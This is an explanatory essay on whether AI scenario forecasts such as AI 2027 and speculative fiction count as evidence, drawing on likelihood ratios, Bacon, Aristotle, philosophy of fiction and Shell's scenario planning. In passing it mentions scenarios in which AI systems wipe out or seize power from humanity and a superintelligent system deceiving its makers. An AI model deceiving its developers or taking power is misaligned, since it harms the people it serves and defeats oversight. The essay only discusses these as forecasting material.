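# Whether scenario narratives and speculative fiction can provide evidence for AI forecasting and planning

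## What scenarios, forecasts and fiction are, and what evidence means

Scenario narratives are written accounts of how the future could unfold. Oil companies and climate scientists have long used them, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too, partly because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet and have left no record to study. Some include dates and figures, while others are close to novels. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on them when forming beliefs about AI or planning for it.

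The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a long story published online in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its systems far surpass people. The story then splits into two endings, a race in which the AIs wipe out humanity and a more hopeful slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's draft in livelier prose. The team presents the story as its best guess and says its goal is predictive accuracy.

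Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI progress, thinks this is the wrong label. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column in The Star, took a middle position, describing it as carefully researched science fiction with the authors' best guesses as plot points.

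Marcus grants that the story in *AI 2027* is conceivable and has some very small probability of coming true exactly as written. Kokotajlo also called the chance of this exact sequence extremely small in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, published by jasmi.news as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. They disagree about whether reading *AI 2027* should change a person's beliefs about the future, and calling the text a forecast or fiction doesn't settle that.

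### The main terms

A scenario describes one course that events could take, as a series of causally linked steps. *AI 2027*, for example, contains many such steps. By April 2027 in the story, a US company has built an AI that codes better than any human, China has stolen a copy, and research is therefore accelerating in both countries. A statement such as "AI will write most software by 2027" is a prediction rather than a scenario, because it has no steps.

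A scenario forecast is a dated scenario that its author offers as a best guess. *AI 2027* is one, and its best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) was the single most likely year, or mode. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of AGI, were somewhat later. This happens when a forecaster thinks AGI might take a very long time, because the late possibilities together make the median later without making any one late year the most likely.

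Scenario planning means testing decisions against several contrasting scenarios, usually without giving them probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the scenario set *Advanced AI possible futures* for this sort of use. CFG began by listing 25 parameters that could shape the path of AI. Two of the resulting stories start from the assumption that AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling and smaller, local models spread. "A bright winter" leads to resilience and wide access, while "Decentralised mayhem" leads to cyberattacks and a public backlash. An official considering a law on freely downloadable models can ask how the law would fare in each.

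Speculative fiction is set in a future or altered world and written mainly for a literary or argumentative purpose. Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future* is an example. The same writing task can produce both speculative fiction and scenario forecasts. Kokotajlo recalled a workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting think tank, where everyone had to write a short story about the future of AI. He and some others wrote dated timelines. Many of the rest wrote about a day in a character's life, for example a woman in 2035 chatting with her AI husband.

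A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play the actors in a developing crisis and decide what each one does. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Each run takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the group's scenario, which the group regards as the last point where the scenario is close to a robust prediction. Most runs end with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to world war.

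Many of these stories center on AI takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes slow takeoff, where progress is continuous and outsiders can watch it, from fast takeoff, where capabilities jump faster than outsiders can follow. Progress in a slow takeoff can still accelerate steeply. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff runs from a superhuman coder in spring 2027 to a "wildly superintelligent" system in 2028.

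*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) classifies scenarios by the question they address, following earlier work on foresight. Predictive scenarios concern what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a chosen target. The AI Futures Project has now written two of these kinds. Fifteen months after *AI 2027*, it published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), another long, detailed scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. It labelled this one a recommendation and expressly not a prediction. So readers can't tell from a text's form (dated, causal, full of particulars) what its authors are claiming for it.

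### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. A wet pavement is usually evidence of rain, but not on a street that the council hoses down every morning, because that pavement would be wet whether or not it had rained.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

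By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to stories, where the observation is that an author wrote a particular thing. For example, a novelist might want to write about AI systems seizing power because that makes a good plot. If she has an 80% chance of finishing the book whether or not such a takeover is likely, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that takeover is likely should still put it at 10% after reading the book, however gripping it was.

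A forecaster with some skill might write scenarios that depict an event with probability 0.6 if it is going to happen and 0.2 if it isn't, a ratio of 3. A reader who gives the event a 10% chance starts with odds of 1 to 9. If her scenario depicts the event, those odds triple to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 events that each looked 10% likely, 10 happen and 90 don't. The forecaster depicts 6 of the 10 and 18 of the 90, so 24 events appear in her scenarios and 6 of those happen. Although three quarters of the events she depicts never happen, her scenarios are still evidence, because 25% of those events come true and a reader would otherwise have expected 10%. Her omissions are also informative, because only 4 of the 76 events she leaves out happen, or about 5%.

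These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Calculating the ratio for an actual author requires knowing how often the author depicted things that later happened and how often the author depicted things that didn't. A list of successful predictions gives neither rate. A second forecaster who depicts the same event adds another factor of 3 only if she came up with it independently, and people who write about AI tend to read one another's work.

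The ratio also makes Kokotajlo's own account of how his work differs from fiction somewhat more precise. He told Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, and that it is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. A writer who picks events for their drama would pick them as readily in a safe world as in a dangerous one, which pushes the ratio towards 1. That seems right, but sincerity doesn't guarantee a higher ratio, because a forecaster can try hard to be accurate and still make guesses that have no connection with what happens.

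Part of the dispute over *AI 2027* is a factual disagreement about how it was written. Marcus suspects that the authors began with a particular nightmare and then tried to make it vivid, in which case they would have produced much the same story in either kind of world. The authors report that they wrote forward one period at a time, with no ending in mind. If so, and if they also understand the subject, the likelihood ratio could be well above 1.

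Different sentences in one text can have different ratios. The treaty politics in *AI 2040* are poor evidence that Washington and Beijing will strike a deal, because the authors were describing what they want to happen. They say they find it plausible enough to aim for, which is slight evidence. But they also predict that without decisive government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Readers can treat that date like any other forecast from this team.

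All of this concerns only what a reader can infer from the fact that someone wrote a story. A story might also give reasons that readers can check for themselves, and then the author's reliability hardly matters. The question of whether invented stories can do this is much older than AI, and Francis Bacon took a position on it in 1605.

### Four claims that a story might support

Whether a story counts as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. For example, a scenario in which a foreign government steals the most advanced AI model from an American company might be used to support at least four claims.

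One claim a story might support is that the theft of an AI model is possible. A single sound example is enough to establish this, but people can imagine things that can't happen, and a writer can easily skip a step that nobody knows how to carry out. Marcus makes this complaint about *AI 2027*, in which each AI system is replaced by a better one without, in his view, any real mechanism for building it. A story that explains how the thieves get past the company's defences is better evidence that the theft is possible than one that only says the model was stolen.

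The claim that the theft is probable is much stronger. To judge it, a reader needs some idea of all the ways the theft might not happen, and one story contains almost none of them. The full plot of a detailed scenario is bound to be improbable, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. "Some government steals some leading model before 2030" is much more likely than any single story of how it does so. Kokotajlo relies on this difference when he concedes that his exact scenario won't occur but expects it to broadly resemble what happens.

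Someone might instead use the story to support the claim that a plan would survive the theft. Low probability is not a strong objection to this use, just as a fire drill doesn't require a likely fire. *AI 2027* compares itself to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026) argues that most published proposals for managing rapid AI progress stay abstract, and that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely even once. Surviving one story is weak support for a plan if the plan's designer also chose the story. *AI 2027* also states that it aimed for accuracy, so its use as a drill doesn't answer a complaint about its probability.

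Finally, the story might support the claim that people fear or expect such a theft, which could be true even if the theft were impossible. Kieslich and colleagues collected this kind of evidence by asking 119 residents of the European Union to each write a fictional scenario of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about generative AI and the news. They then compared the harms imagined by news consumers, technology developers and content producers.

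The likelihood ratio applies here as well. The researchers asked for "risks or negative impacts", so optimistic respondents would also have written gloomy stories, and the gloom is no evidence that respondents were pessimistic. The harms they chose are better evidence of what worried them, because the instructions left that choice open. But the researchers offered a £2 bonus for the top tenth of scenarios, judged partly on creativity, so some respondents may have passed over their most ordinary worry for a more inventive one.

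### The finished text and the writing of it

Readers get only the finished text, but its authors can also benefit from the work of producing it, even if the text is wrong or nobody else ever sees it.

Kokotajlo gave Sun an example from an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI. As he worked through a race between companies, it occurred to him that firms a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a motive to call for safety rules and transparency, because they no longer benefited from the lack of them. He says he would not have thought of this hypothesis without writing the scenario.

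A stranger example comes from a war game the team played while preparing *AI 2027*. Some players proposed having their superhuman AIs build a reliable lie detector, which changed the rest of the game. Each side in a treaty could question the other's leaders every day about cheating, so agreements that had looked hopeless became feasible. The president also used the device to test his own people for loyalty, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

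These are an author's own reports of what he found instructive. They are decent evidence that writing and gaming produce ideas, but much weaker evidence that the ideas are correct. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew what is now a standard distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone comes to think of an idea, and the context of justification, which is what gives anyone reason to believe it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said late in life that the ring structure of benzene had come to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for or against the ring. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained, among other things, how many distinct compounds they could make by swapping atoms on the molecule.

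Like the ring before anyone had counted the compounds, the lie detector is an untested idea. It came up in a game, and the players assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could probably build one. Whether it could depends on facts about human brains and behaviour that the players could not establish by playing.

Reichenbach's distinction is less clear in one case, when a person's hunches have a good record. Her having a particular hunch is then some reason to believe it, even before anyone has checked the details. The forecaster with the ratio of 3 is such a person. Her readers would be right to move from 10% to 25% even if they had no idea how she arrives at her scenarios, as long as someone has counted her misses as well as her hits.

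## Francis Bacon on poetry, and whether invented stories can teach anything new

In 1605 Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and member of parliament, published *The advancement of learning* (first printed as *The tvvoo Bookes of Francis Bacon*). The book surveys the branches of human knowledge to find the ones that scholars had neglected, and it gives poetry five paragraphs. A common summary of those paragraphs is that poetry only dramatises what philosophy has already established. If that is all a story can do, *AI 2027* might make its authors' opinions vivid, but it couldn't give readers any new reason to share them.

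### Poetry as feigned history

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon* explains that Bacon matched three branches of learning to three mental faculties: history to memory, poetry to imagination, and philosophy to reason. Philosophy here included physics and medicine. Bacon used "poetry" to mean invented stories. He treated verse as a matter of style and said the substance of poetry was "feigned history", which could be written just as well in prose, so his definition includes *AI 2027*.

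Bacon wrote that a historian has to keep to what happened, but a poet can join things that nature keeps apart, because imagination is "not tied to the laws of matter". He thought poets use this freedom in predictable ways. They invent grander deeds because real ones are too small to satisfy people, reward virtue and punish vice because real outcomes often don't match merit, and add surprises and reversals because real life is repetitive. He thought poetry works "by submitting the shows of things to the desires of the mind", whereas reason bends the mind to the nature of things.

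That is a serious charge to anyone who wants to know what is true, but Bacon meant it partly as a compliment. In the same sentence, he was explaining why people had always thought poetry a little divine. His list is more useful than a general warning against fiction because a reader can use it to see in which directions a story is likely to be wrong. In *AI 2027*, haste leads to human extinction and caution leads to survival, which is how a moralist would have arranged it. Haste might really be that dangerous, but a reader who knows Bacon's list has a reason to check that step with extra care.

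Bacon divided poetry into narrative, representative and parabolical. Narrative poetry imitates history and is usually about war or love. Representative poetry is drama, which shows actions as if they were happening now. Parabolical poetry tells a story to make a particular point, as Aesop's fables do. Bacon thought parables could be used either to make a difficult idea easier to grasp or to hide a secret about religion, politics or philosophy from most readers.

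In *De Augmentis*, the expanded Latin version of 1623, one of Bacon's examples of the teaching use is the fable that Menenius Agrippa used to end a revolt in ancient Rome. According to the historian Livy, the common people had walked out of the city, and Menenius told them how the parts of a body once refused to feed the idle belly and then wasted away along with it. The people came back, but the fable gave them no evidence that the Senate nourished Rome as a belly nourishes a body, so they had to believe that already or take his word for it.

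### Whether the common summary fits Bacon

Bacon's account of poetry as a way to teach supports the summary. In 1605 he wrote that the ancients relied on parables because they had to express points of reason too subtle for most people. In 1623 he added that the conclusions of reason were "new and strange" in ancient times. In both versions, someone reasons their way to a conclusion and then uses a story to pass it on. In *Bacon's Literary Quest for Scientific Knowledge*, the literary scholar Mickaël Popelard describes the general assumption behind this reading, which is that philosophy acquires knowledge and literature entertains people or illustrates what philosophers have found. Even here, "established" is too strong, because Bacon was talking about ideas that hardly anyone had yet accepted.

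People who reject the summary can point to Bacon's remark that "parables were before arguments", as hieroglyphics came before letters. The remark supports them less in context, where Bacon presented parables as a substitute for people who lacked examples and subtlety, than it does alone, where it could mean that people thought in stories before they could reason in any other way. Bacon also said that parables keep their force in every age, because arguments are less vivid and real examples less fitting. A teacher benefits from being able to invent a case that matches the lesson exactly. But the match doesn't help someone who doubts the lesson, because a writer can construct an example to fit a false claim as easily as a true one, so the good fit has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

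Bacon also discussed a Greek myth in which the gods defeat the giants, and the earth, the giants' mother, gives birth to Fame in revenge. Interpreters took this to mean that when a king crushes an open revolt, the people's anger comes out as slander instead. Bacon admired the reading, but he thought that in many such cases the story came before its lesson: "the fable was first, and the exposition devised". He called the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus vain for reading Stoic doctrines into the old poets, and he was sure that Homer had no such meanings in mind.

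This counts against the summary, since a poet with no doctrine in mind wasn't dramatising one. But it gives little support to the idea that we can learn from stories, because the lesson came from the interpreter. Someone with different politics could have read the same myth as a warning against crushing revolts at all.

The best evidence in Bacon against the summary is his statement that we owe more to poets than to the works of philosophers for the expression of "affections, passions, corruptions, and customs". Later in the same book, when he discussed how feelings arise, how people calm them and how one passion can hold another in check, he called poets and historians "the best doctors of this knowledge". If poets had only dramatised what the philosophers had written, they could not have done better than the philosophers on this subject.

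Bacon credits poets only with knowledge of human beings, whom they had watched all their lives. He doesn't suggest that they can teach anyone about the tides. The same limit seems reasonable for stories about AI. A good novelist may understand how a frightened president or a jealous researcher would behave, but that doesn't give her special insight into how an AI system will behave after training.

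By 1623 Bacon had changed his mind about the old myths. In *De Augmentis* he ranked parables above other poetry and was inclined to think that many ancient fables contained a hidden meaning. In 1605 he had found nothing lacking in poetry, but now he listed the interpretation of these fables as work still to be done, and he supplied some examples. In one, Pan finds the missing goddess Ceres by chance while hunting, after the other gods have searched for her in vain. In *Advancement of Learning*, another English translation of the 1623 book, Bacon explains the story as meaning that useful discoveries come from experience of nature and not from abstract philosophy.

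That was what Bacon himself had been arguing for years. He also read Pan's horns, broad at the base and narrow at the top, as nature's rise from individuals to species to ever wider classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own natural philosophy was also a pyramid, with collected observations at the bottom. He seems to have read his own theory into the myth, as he had criticised Chrysippus for doing. If every reader can find his own theory in a myth, the myth isn't evidence for any of the theories.

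Bacon made a different complaint about fiction when he attacked the popular magic of his day. In *Advancement of Learning* he wrote that this magic differed from true knowledge of nature as much as the romances of King Arthur differ from Julius Caesar's own account of his wars. Caesar, he added, achieved more than the invented heroes did, though not by the methods found in romances. On this view, a romance can understate what is possible and still be useless to a general, because its heroes win by methods that don't exist. Marcus makes the same sort of complaint about the missing mechanisms in *AI 2027*.

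### Bacon's own invented story

Bacon wrote feigned history himself, after years of failing to get a research institute built. In a speech he wrote for the 1594 Christmas revels at Gray's Inn, one of London's law schools, a counsellor urges a prince to create a library, a garden, a collection of machines and a laboratory. In private notes of 1608, Bacon planned a college for inventors, with money for travel and experiments. Nothing came of these plans, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When he dedicated his main philosophical work to King James in 1620, the king joked that, like the peace of God, it passed all understanding.

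Bacon's unfinished *New Atlantis*, published after his death in 1626, describes an island that has had such an institute, called Salomon's House, for 1,900 years. Among its fellows, Merchants of Light travel abroad to collect books and experiments, Pioneers try new experiments, and Interpreters of Nature turn the results into general principles. Bacon's chaplain, William Rawley, explained in a preface that Bacon devised the fable to "exhibit therein a model or description of a college". This fits the common summary well, since Bacon had the theory first and wrote the story to display it.

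Popelard argues that the story does more than that, because Bacon's fiction contains some ideas that appear nowhere else in his work and its gaps make readers think for themselves. For instance, the king of the island hardly appears, so readers have to decide who really governs it. If some of the ideas are original to the fiction, Bacon used it for discovery as well as teaching, although this does not show that the ideas were good. The claim about readers is harder to assess because Popelard relies mainly on what Bacon and Rawley wrote, and much less on what any reader went on to do.

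The usual evidence that *New Atlantis* influenced its readers is the Royal Society, England's first lasting scientific academy, founded in 1660. Joseph Glanvill, an early fellow, called Salomon's House a prophetic scheme of the society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a historian who described the founding as a victory for Bacon's project of collaborative and useful research. But that project also included his philosophical books, and admirers such as Samuel Hartlib had been promoting his ideas for two decades by then, so it is hard to say how much credit *New Atlantis* deserves. Even if it deserves a great deal, the fact that readers built an institution because they had read about it doesn't show that Bacon was good at prediction.

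The Royal Society also differed from Salomon's House in ways that matter to anyone using a story as a plan. The fellows of Salomon's House swear an oath of secrecy and sometimes withhold inventions even from the state, whereas the Royal Society's secretary launched a scientific journal in 1665. Bacon made a research institute easy to picture, with caves 600 fathoms deep and towers half a mile high, but he didn't work out how anyone would pay for it. Its fellows never seem to run short of money. The Royal Society had a charter from Charles II but no endowment, and its members were often behind with their subscriptions.

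### Aristotle and Sidney

Bacon's poet is free to ignore how the world works. Aristotle had taken nearly the opposite view almost two thousand years earlier, in chapter 9 of the *Poetics*. He wrote that a historian tells what happened, such as what the Athenian general Alcibiades did, while a poet tells what would happen, according to probability or necessity. He thought poetry more philosophical than history because it shows what a certain kind of person would say or do in a certain kind of situation. He thought the worst plots were episodic ones, in which events follow one another without probability or necessity.

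This is a good standard for a scenario, and *AI 2027* claims to have followed roughly the same one by working forward one period at a time. But the standard depends on whose sense of probability the writer uses. Aristotle was largely concerned with what convinces an audience, and he advised poets to prefer a plausible impossibility to an implausible possibility. He admired plots with the effect of a story from Argos, in which a statue of a man named Mitys fell on and killed the person responsible for Mitys's death. Aristotle observed that such things do not seem to happen by chance. But this death presumably did, and audiences like the story because it looks like justice, as Bacon would have predicted.

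So a writer who follows Aristotle's advice produces a story that people find plausible. How much the story reveals about the world depends on how good people's sense of plausibility is. It may be quite good for family quarrels, because everyone has seen some, but people have no such experience of an AI system redesigning itself into something far cleverer than they are.

The poet and courtier Philip Sidney defended fiction in another way in *An Apology for Poetry* (1595). Critics had accused poets of lying, and Sidney answered that the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth". A child at a play who sees "Thebes" written on an old door doesn't believe that the door is in Thebes. The defence works, but it also means that nobody can take the poet's word for something she hasn't asserted. *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess, so it can't use Sidney's defence, but readers can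 treat it as testimony.

Sidney still thought that poets taught people things. Someone who had never seen a rhinoceros, he wrote, could memorise a description of one without really knowing the animal, but would understand as soon as he saw a good painting. It is a poor example, because the picture of a rhinoceros that most Europeans knew was a 1515 woodcut by Albrecht Dürer, who had never seen the animal either. He gave it armour plates and a small extra horn on its back, and people copied the picture for more than two centuries. They would have felt just as sure that they knew what a rhinoceros looked like if every detail had been right.

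### Whether readers learn from fiction

Philosophers of art still argue about this. The American philosopher Jerome Stolnitz gave the best-known statement of the sceptical side in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992). He asked what truth a reader takes away from *Pride and Prejudice*, and his answer was roughly that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart, which nobody needs a novel to learn. He also argued that art doesn't confirm the truths it suggests, because a novelist offers only a story about invented people, without the method for checking a claim that a scientist provides.

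Charles Dickens's *Bleak House* shows how serious the problem of confirmation is. In the novel, a lawsuit in the Court of Chancery drags on until it has consumed the whole estate, and a character dies by spontaneous combustion. When people objected, Dickens defended both in a preface, citing a real Chancery suit that had run for nearly twenty years and cost £70,000, and about thirty recorded cases of people bursting into flames. He was right about Chancery but wrong about combustion. The novel presents both with equal conviction, and even Dickens had to argue for them outside the story.

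Martha Nussbaum, who writes on ethics and literature, would reject how Stolnitz sets up the test. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990) she argued that part of moral knowledge is the ability to notice what matters in a particular situation, and that no summary can preserve it. On this view, the one-line moral of *Pride and Prejudice* is trivial because it leaves out what the reader learned, which is how to watch people more carefully. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, and it implies that fiction teaches a skill, which psychologists can test.

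The tests so far are not encouraging. In 2013 the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. In 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues repeated the comparison with almost 800 people and found no such benefit. People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives tend to score higher, but that might be because perceptive people enjoy novels more. These results don't rule out Nussbaum's view, which was about long acquaintance with great novels rather than reading a short extract.

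Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art at St Andrews, answered the problem of confirmation by arguing that readers can test what a novel suggests against their own experience. They have to look outside the novel to do this, but confirming a history book also requires looking outside it. He also thinks that guided imagining can teach people about themselves. Someone who imagines a terrible choice in detail may find out what she values. An official who reads a story about an AI company hiding a dangerous model could learn what she would want to know first, but she can't find out by imagining it whether companies will behave that way.

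Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, compares fiction to a sample. A tailor's swatch shows the colour and weave of a cloth, though not its size or shape, and a customer who understands the convention can learn a lot from it. Elgin argues that a novel can similarly pick out a pattern that is hard to see amid everything else in ordinary life. She points out that laboratory experiments are artificial for the same reason. But a swatch is informative because the tailor cut it from the cloth he is selling, and OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, is not a sample in that sense. *AI 2027* bases OpenBrain on its writers' beliefs about real companies, so the portrayal can show those beliefs clearly but cannot test them.

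Gregory Currie, a British philosopher, accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction but thinks its defenders have claimed far more than they can support. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), he argued that a feeling of insight is poor evidence of having learned something, and that literary culture has few ways of catching a novelist's mistakes. Critics rarely mark a novel down because its psychology is false, whereas scientists who publish a bad result risk correction by other scientists. This difference seems to favour scenario forecasts over novels, since *AI 2027*, for example, gives dates and figures that other people can check. On this view, fiction can plausibly sharpen attention and suggest ideas, but it is weak evidence of how often anything happens.

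### What a thought experiment can show

Some imagined cases do appear to prove things, and defenders of fiction often cite them. The standard example is in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638). Aristotle's followers believed that heavier bodies fall faster, and Galileo's spokesman, Salviati, tries to refute one of them, Simplicio, without an experiment. He asks Simplicio to imagine tying together a large stone that falls at a speed of eight units and a small one that falls at four.

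1. Simplicio believes that a heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
2. He also agrees that when someone ties a slow body to a fast one, the slow one holds the fast one back and the fast one pulls the slow one along. The tied pair should therefore fall at a speed between four and eight.
3. The tied pair weighs more than the large stone alone. By Simplicio's first belief, it should therefore fall faster than eight.
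4. The pair can't fall both slower than eight and faster than eight, so at least one of Simplicio's beliefs is false.

Galileo gave up the first belief and concluded that large and small bodies of the same material fall at the same speed. The reasoning is easier to see with two identical stones. They fall at the same speed, so if the speed of a tied pair always lies between the speeds of its parts, the pair must also fall at that speed, although it weighs twice as much. Adding a third stone triples the weight without changing the speed, so weight makes no difference as long as step 2 holds.

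The argument depends on step 2, which logic alone doesn't guarantee. Tandem skydivers are a counterexample. Two people strapped together have about twice the weight of one person but much less than twice the air resistance, so they fall faster than either would alone, and the instructor releases a small parachute to slow them down. Galileo knew that air made a difference, and his conclusion is exact only without it. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, and they landed together. The imagined stones showed that Simplicio's beliefs couldn't all be true, but it took observation to find out which one fails and under what conditions.

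John Norton, a philosopher of physics, holds that thought experiments are arguments in disguise. On his account, the numbered steps contain everything Galileo's case can teach, and the stones and string are picturesque but unnecessary. People should therefore judge a thought experiment like any other argument, by whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

Tamar Szabó Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, objected in 1998 that Simplicio could have said that two tied stones are not quite one body and not quite two, and that their speed depends on how tightly the string joins them. The numbered steps don't rule this out, yet hardly anyone who pictures the stones can believe that tightening the string would change how they fall. Gendler concluded that imagining the case gives people access to knowledge they had never put into words. Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists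 reason, explains that readers build a working mental model of the stones, which behaves realistically because readers have handled solid objects all their lives.

Norton can reply that once someone has put this knowledge into words, it becomes another premise, and the imagined case is an argument again. That seems correct, but Gendler and Nersessian could still be right about how people come to have the premise. Either way, an imagined case can only be as good as the knowledge people bring to it, and most people's knowledge of falling stones is very good.

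### What a story about AI has in common with Galileo's stones

Parts of a scenario can work in the same way, such as Kokotajlo's idea that lagging companies would start calling for safety rules. It assumes that companies tend to support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and that safety rules would hurt the leading company most. As Norton would expect, the argument can be made without the story, and anyone can check its premises by looking at evidence such as how trailing firms in other industries have lobbied.

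A story can also reveal a conflict between beliefs. Suppose an official believes that an AI company will keep its best model secret until it is safe, and also that the government will supervise the company's most dangerous work. A story in which the government learns about the model three months late could show her that the two beliefs don't fit together well. The story can do this even if it is unlikely.

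As a whole, though, a long story about AI is quite different from Galileo's argument. Simplicio had accepted every premise, while readers of *AI 2027* disagree about the most important ones, such as how much AI will speed up AI research. Unlike Galileo's conclusion, a scenario's ending also usually doesn't follow from its premises. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same history until they split, so that history can't logically imply either of them. The authors had to use their judgment at each step to decide what would happen next.

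Galileo's argument would have been the same if he had used bricks, but in a political story, a more cautious president or a leak that comes a month later might change everything after it. Uncertainty also builds up with each step of a story. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of about 35%, while a valid argument with certain premises is still certain after a thousand steps.

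Perhaps the most important difference is what readers know. People picture falling stones correctly because they have seen thousands of things fall. They have also seen ambition, fear and office politics, so Gendler's point may well apply to the human characters in an AI story. But they have no experience of superintelligence, so when a reader finds it obvious that a superintelligent system would or wouldn't deceive its makers, the feeling may come from films or from analogies with people.

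### Using fiction only to propose ideas

One way to avoid these problems is to use stories only to suggest ideas, not to test them. Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, explicitly follows this rule in his preprint *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). The preprint lists 23 things he thinks any general intelligence would need. He argues that progress on one won't bring progress on the others, so making AI models larger will not be enough. Speculative fiction is one of the sources he drew on for possible requirements, and he assigns it wholly to what Reichenbach called the context of discovery, meaning how people arrive at ideas.

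For example, Bakshi finds symbol grounding foreshadowed in Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", a story about a library containing every possible book, nearly all of them meaningless. Symbol grounding is the requirement that a system's words connect to things in the world and not only to other words. Bakshi does not count the story as support. He keeps a candidate on his list only if at least two independent research traditions back it, and he looks for that backing in AI research, anthropology, law and economics.

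Bakshi also makes five predictions and says what would refute them. One is that progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to reasoning about causes. He would count it as refuted if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within a year. He doesn't report testing any of the five, but someone could test them without having read Borges, as the method intends.

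The procedure for separating good ideas from bad ones looks weaker than the rule behind it. Bakshi cut thirty candidates to 23, but he did so by merging seven into other items, and he doesn't report rejecting any because the evidence was against it. Since every candidate survived in some form, survival is little evidence of quality. Searching four large disciplines for supporting literature is also a fairly easy test to pass, since a determined author can find some support for most broad claims about intelligence.

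It is also unclear how much the stories contributed. Bakshi writes that they helped to reveal the constraints, but his account of the method pairs them with problems that researchers had already formulated, such as symbol grounding, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Recognizing a known problem in an old story is much easier than finding a new one there, and it carries the same risk as Bacon's interpretation of Pan. A better trial would have one group draw up a list of candidate constraints from novels and another group draw up a list from academic journals. People who didn't know which list was which would then count how many candidates on each survived testing.

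## How scenario planning uses stories to test decisions

Bakshi used stories to come up with ideas and looked elsewhere for evidence. Scenario planners go further and use stories to test decisions. A story doesn't have to come true to be useful for this, so a planner can accept most of what Bacon said about stories and still use them.

### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning began at RAND, an American research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force in the 1950s. Herman Kahn, a physicist there, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what each side would do next, and he borrowed the word "scenario" for them from the film industry. He wrote them partly because there had been no war between two nuclear-armed sides for him to study. He also thought that officials could avoid awkward questions, such as what a president should do on the second day of a war, by discussing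 deterrence in general terms, and that a detailed story made this harder.

Pierre Wack, head of planning at Shell's French subsidiary, tried applying Kahn's work to the energy business around 1970. As Wack explained in *Scenarios* (1985), Shell's usual planning system looked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same". His team picked two things it couldn't predict: how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, and whether France would keep favouring its national oil companies. Combining two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. Wack was disappointed because they led to obvious, conflicting strategies and gave managers no help in choosing between them. Textbooks still teach this two-by-two grid as a standard way to build scenarios.

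Wack decided that planners should also look hard for what was already certain. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, the river will flood at Rishikesh, in the foothills, within two days, and at Benares about a week after the rain, so anyone who knows about the rain can forecast the flood. He called such events predetermined elements. They belong in every scenario, and only the uncertainties should differ between scenarios.

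### What Shell expected before 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within about three months. The usual story is that Shell anticipated this. According to the magazine strategy+business, scenario planning gave Shell's directors early warning of the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Mind Tools, a publisher of management training, says Shell went from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second in a single year.

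Shell's planners had expected something like this before the company adopted scenario planning. Their long-range studies had concluded that spare oil capacity would soon disappear, that the world would depend on the Gulf for extra supply, and that the Gulf states would limit production to make their oil last. Wack wrote that these alarming results were the reason Shell looked for a new way to plan.

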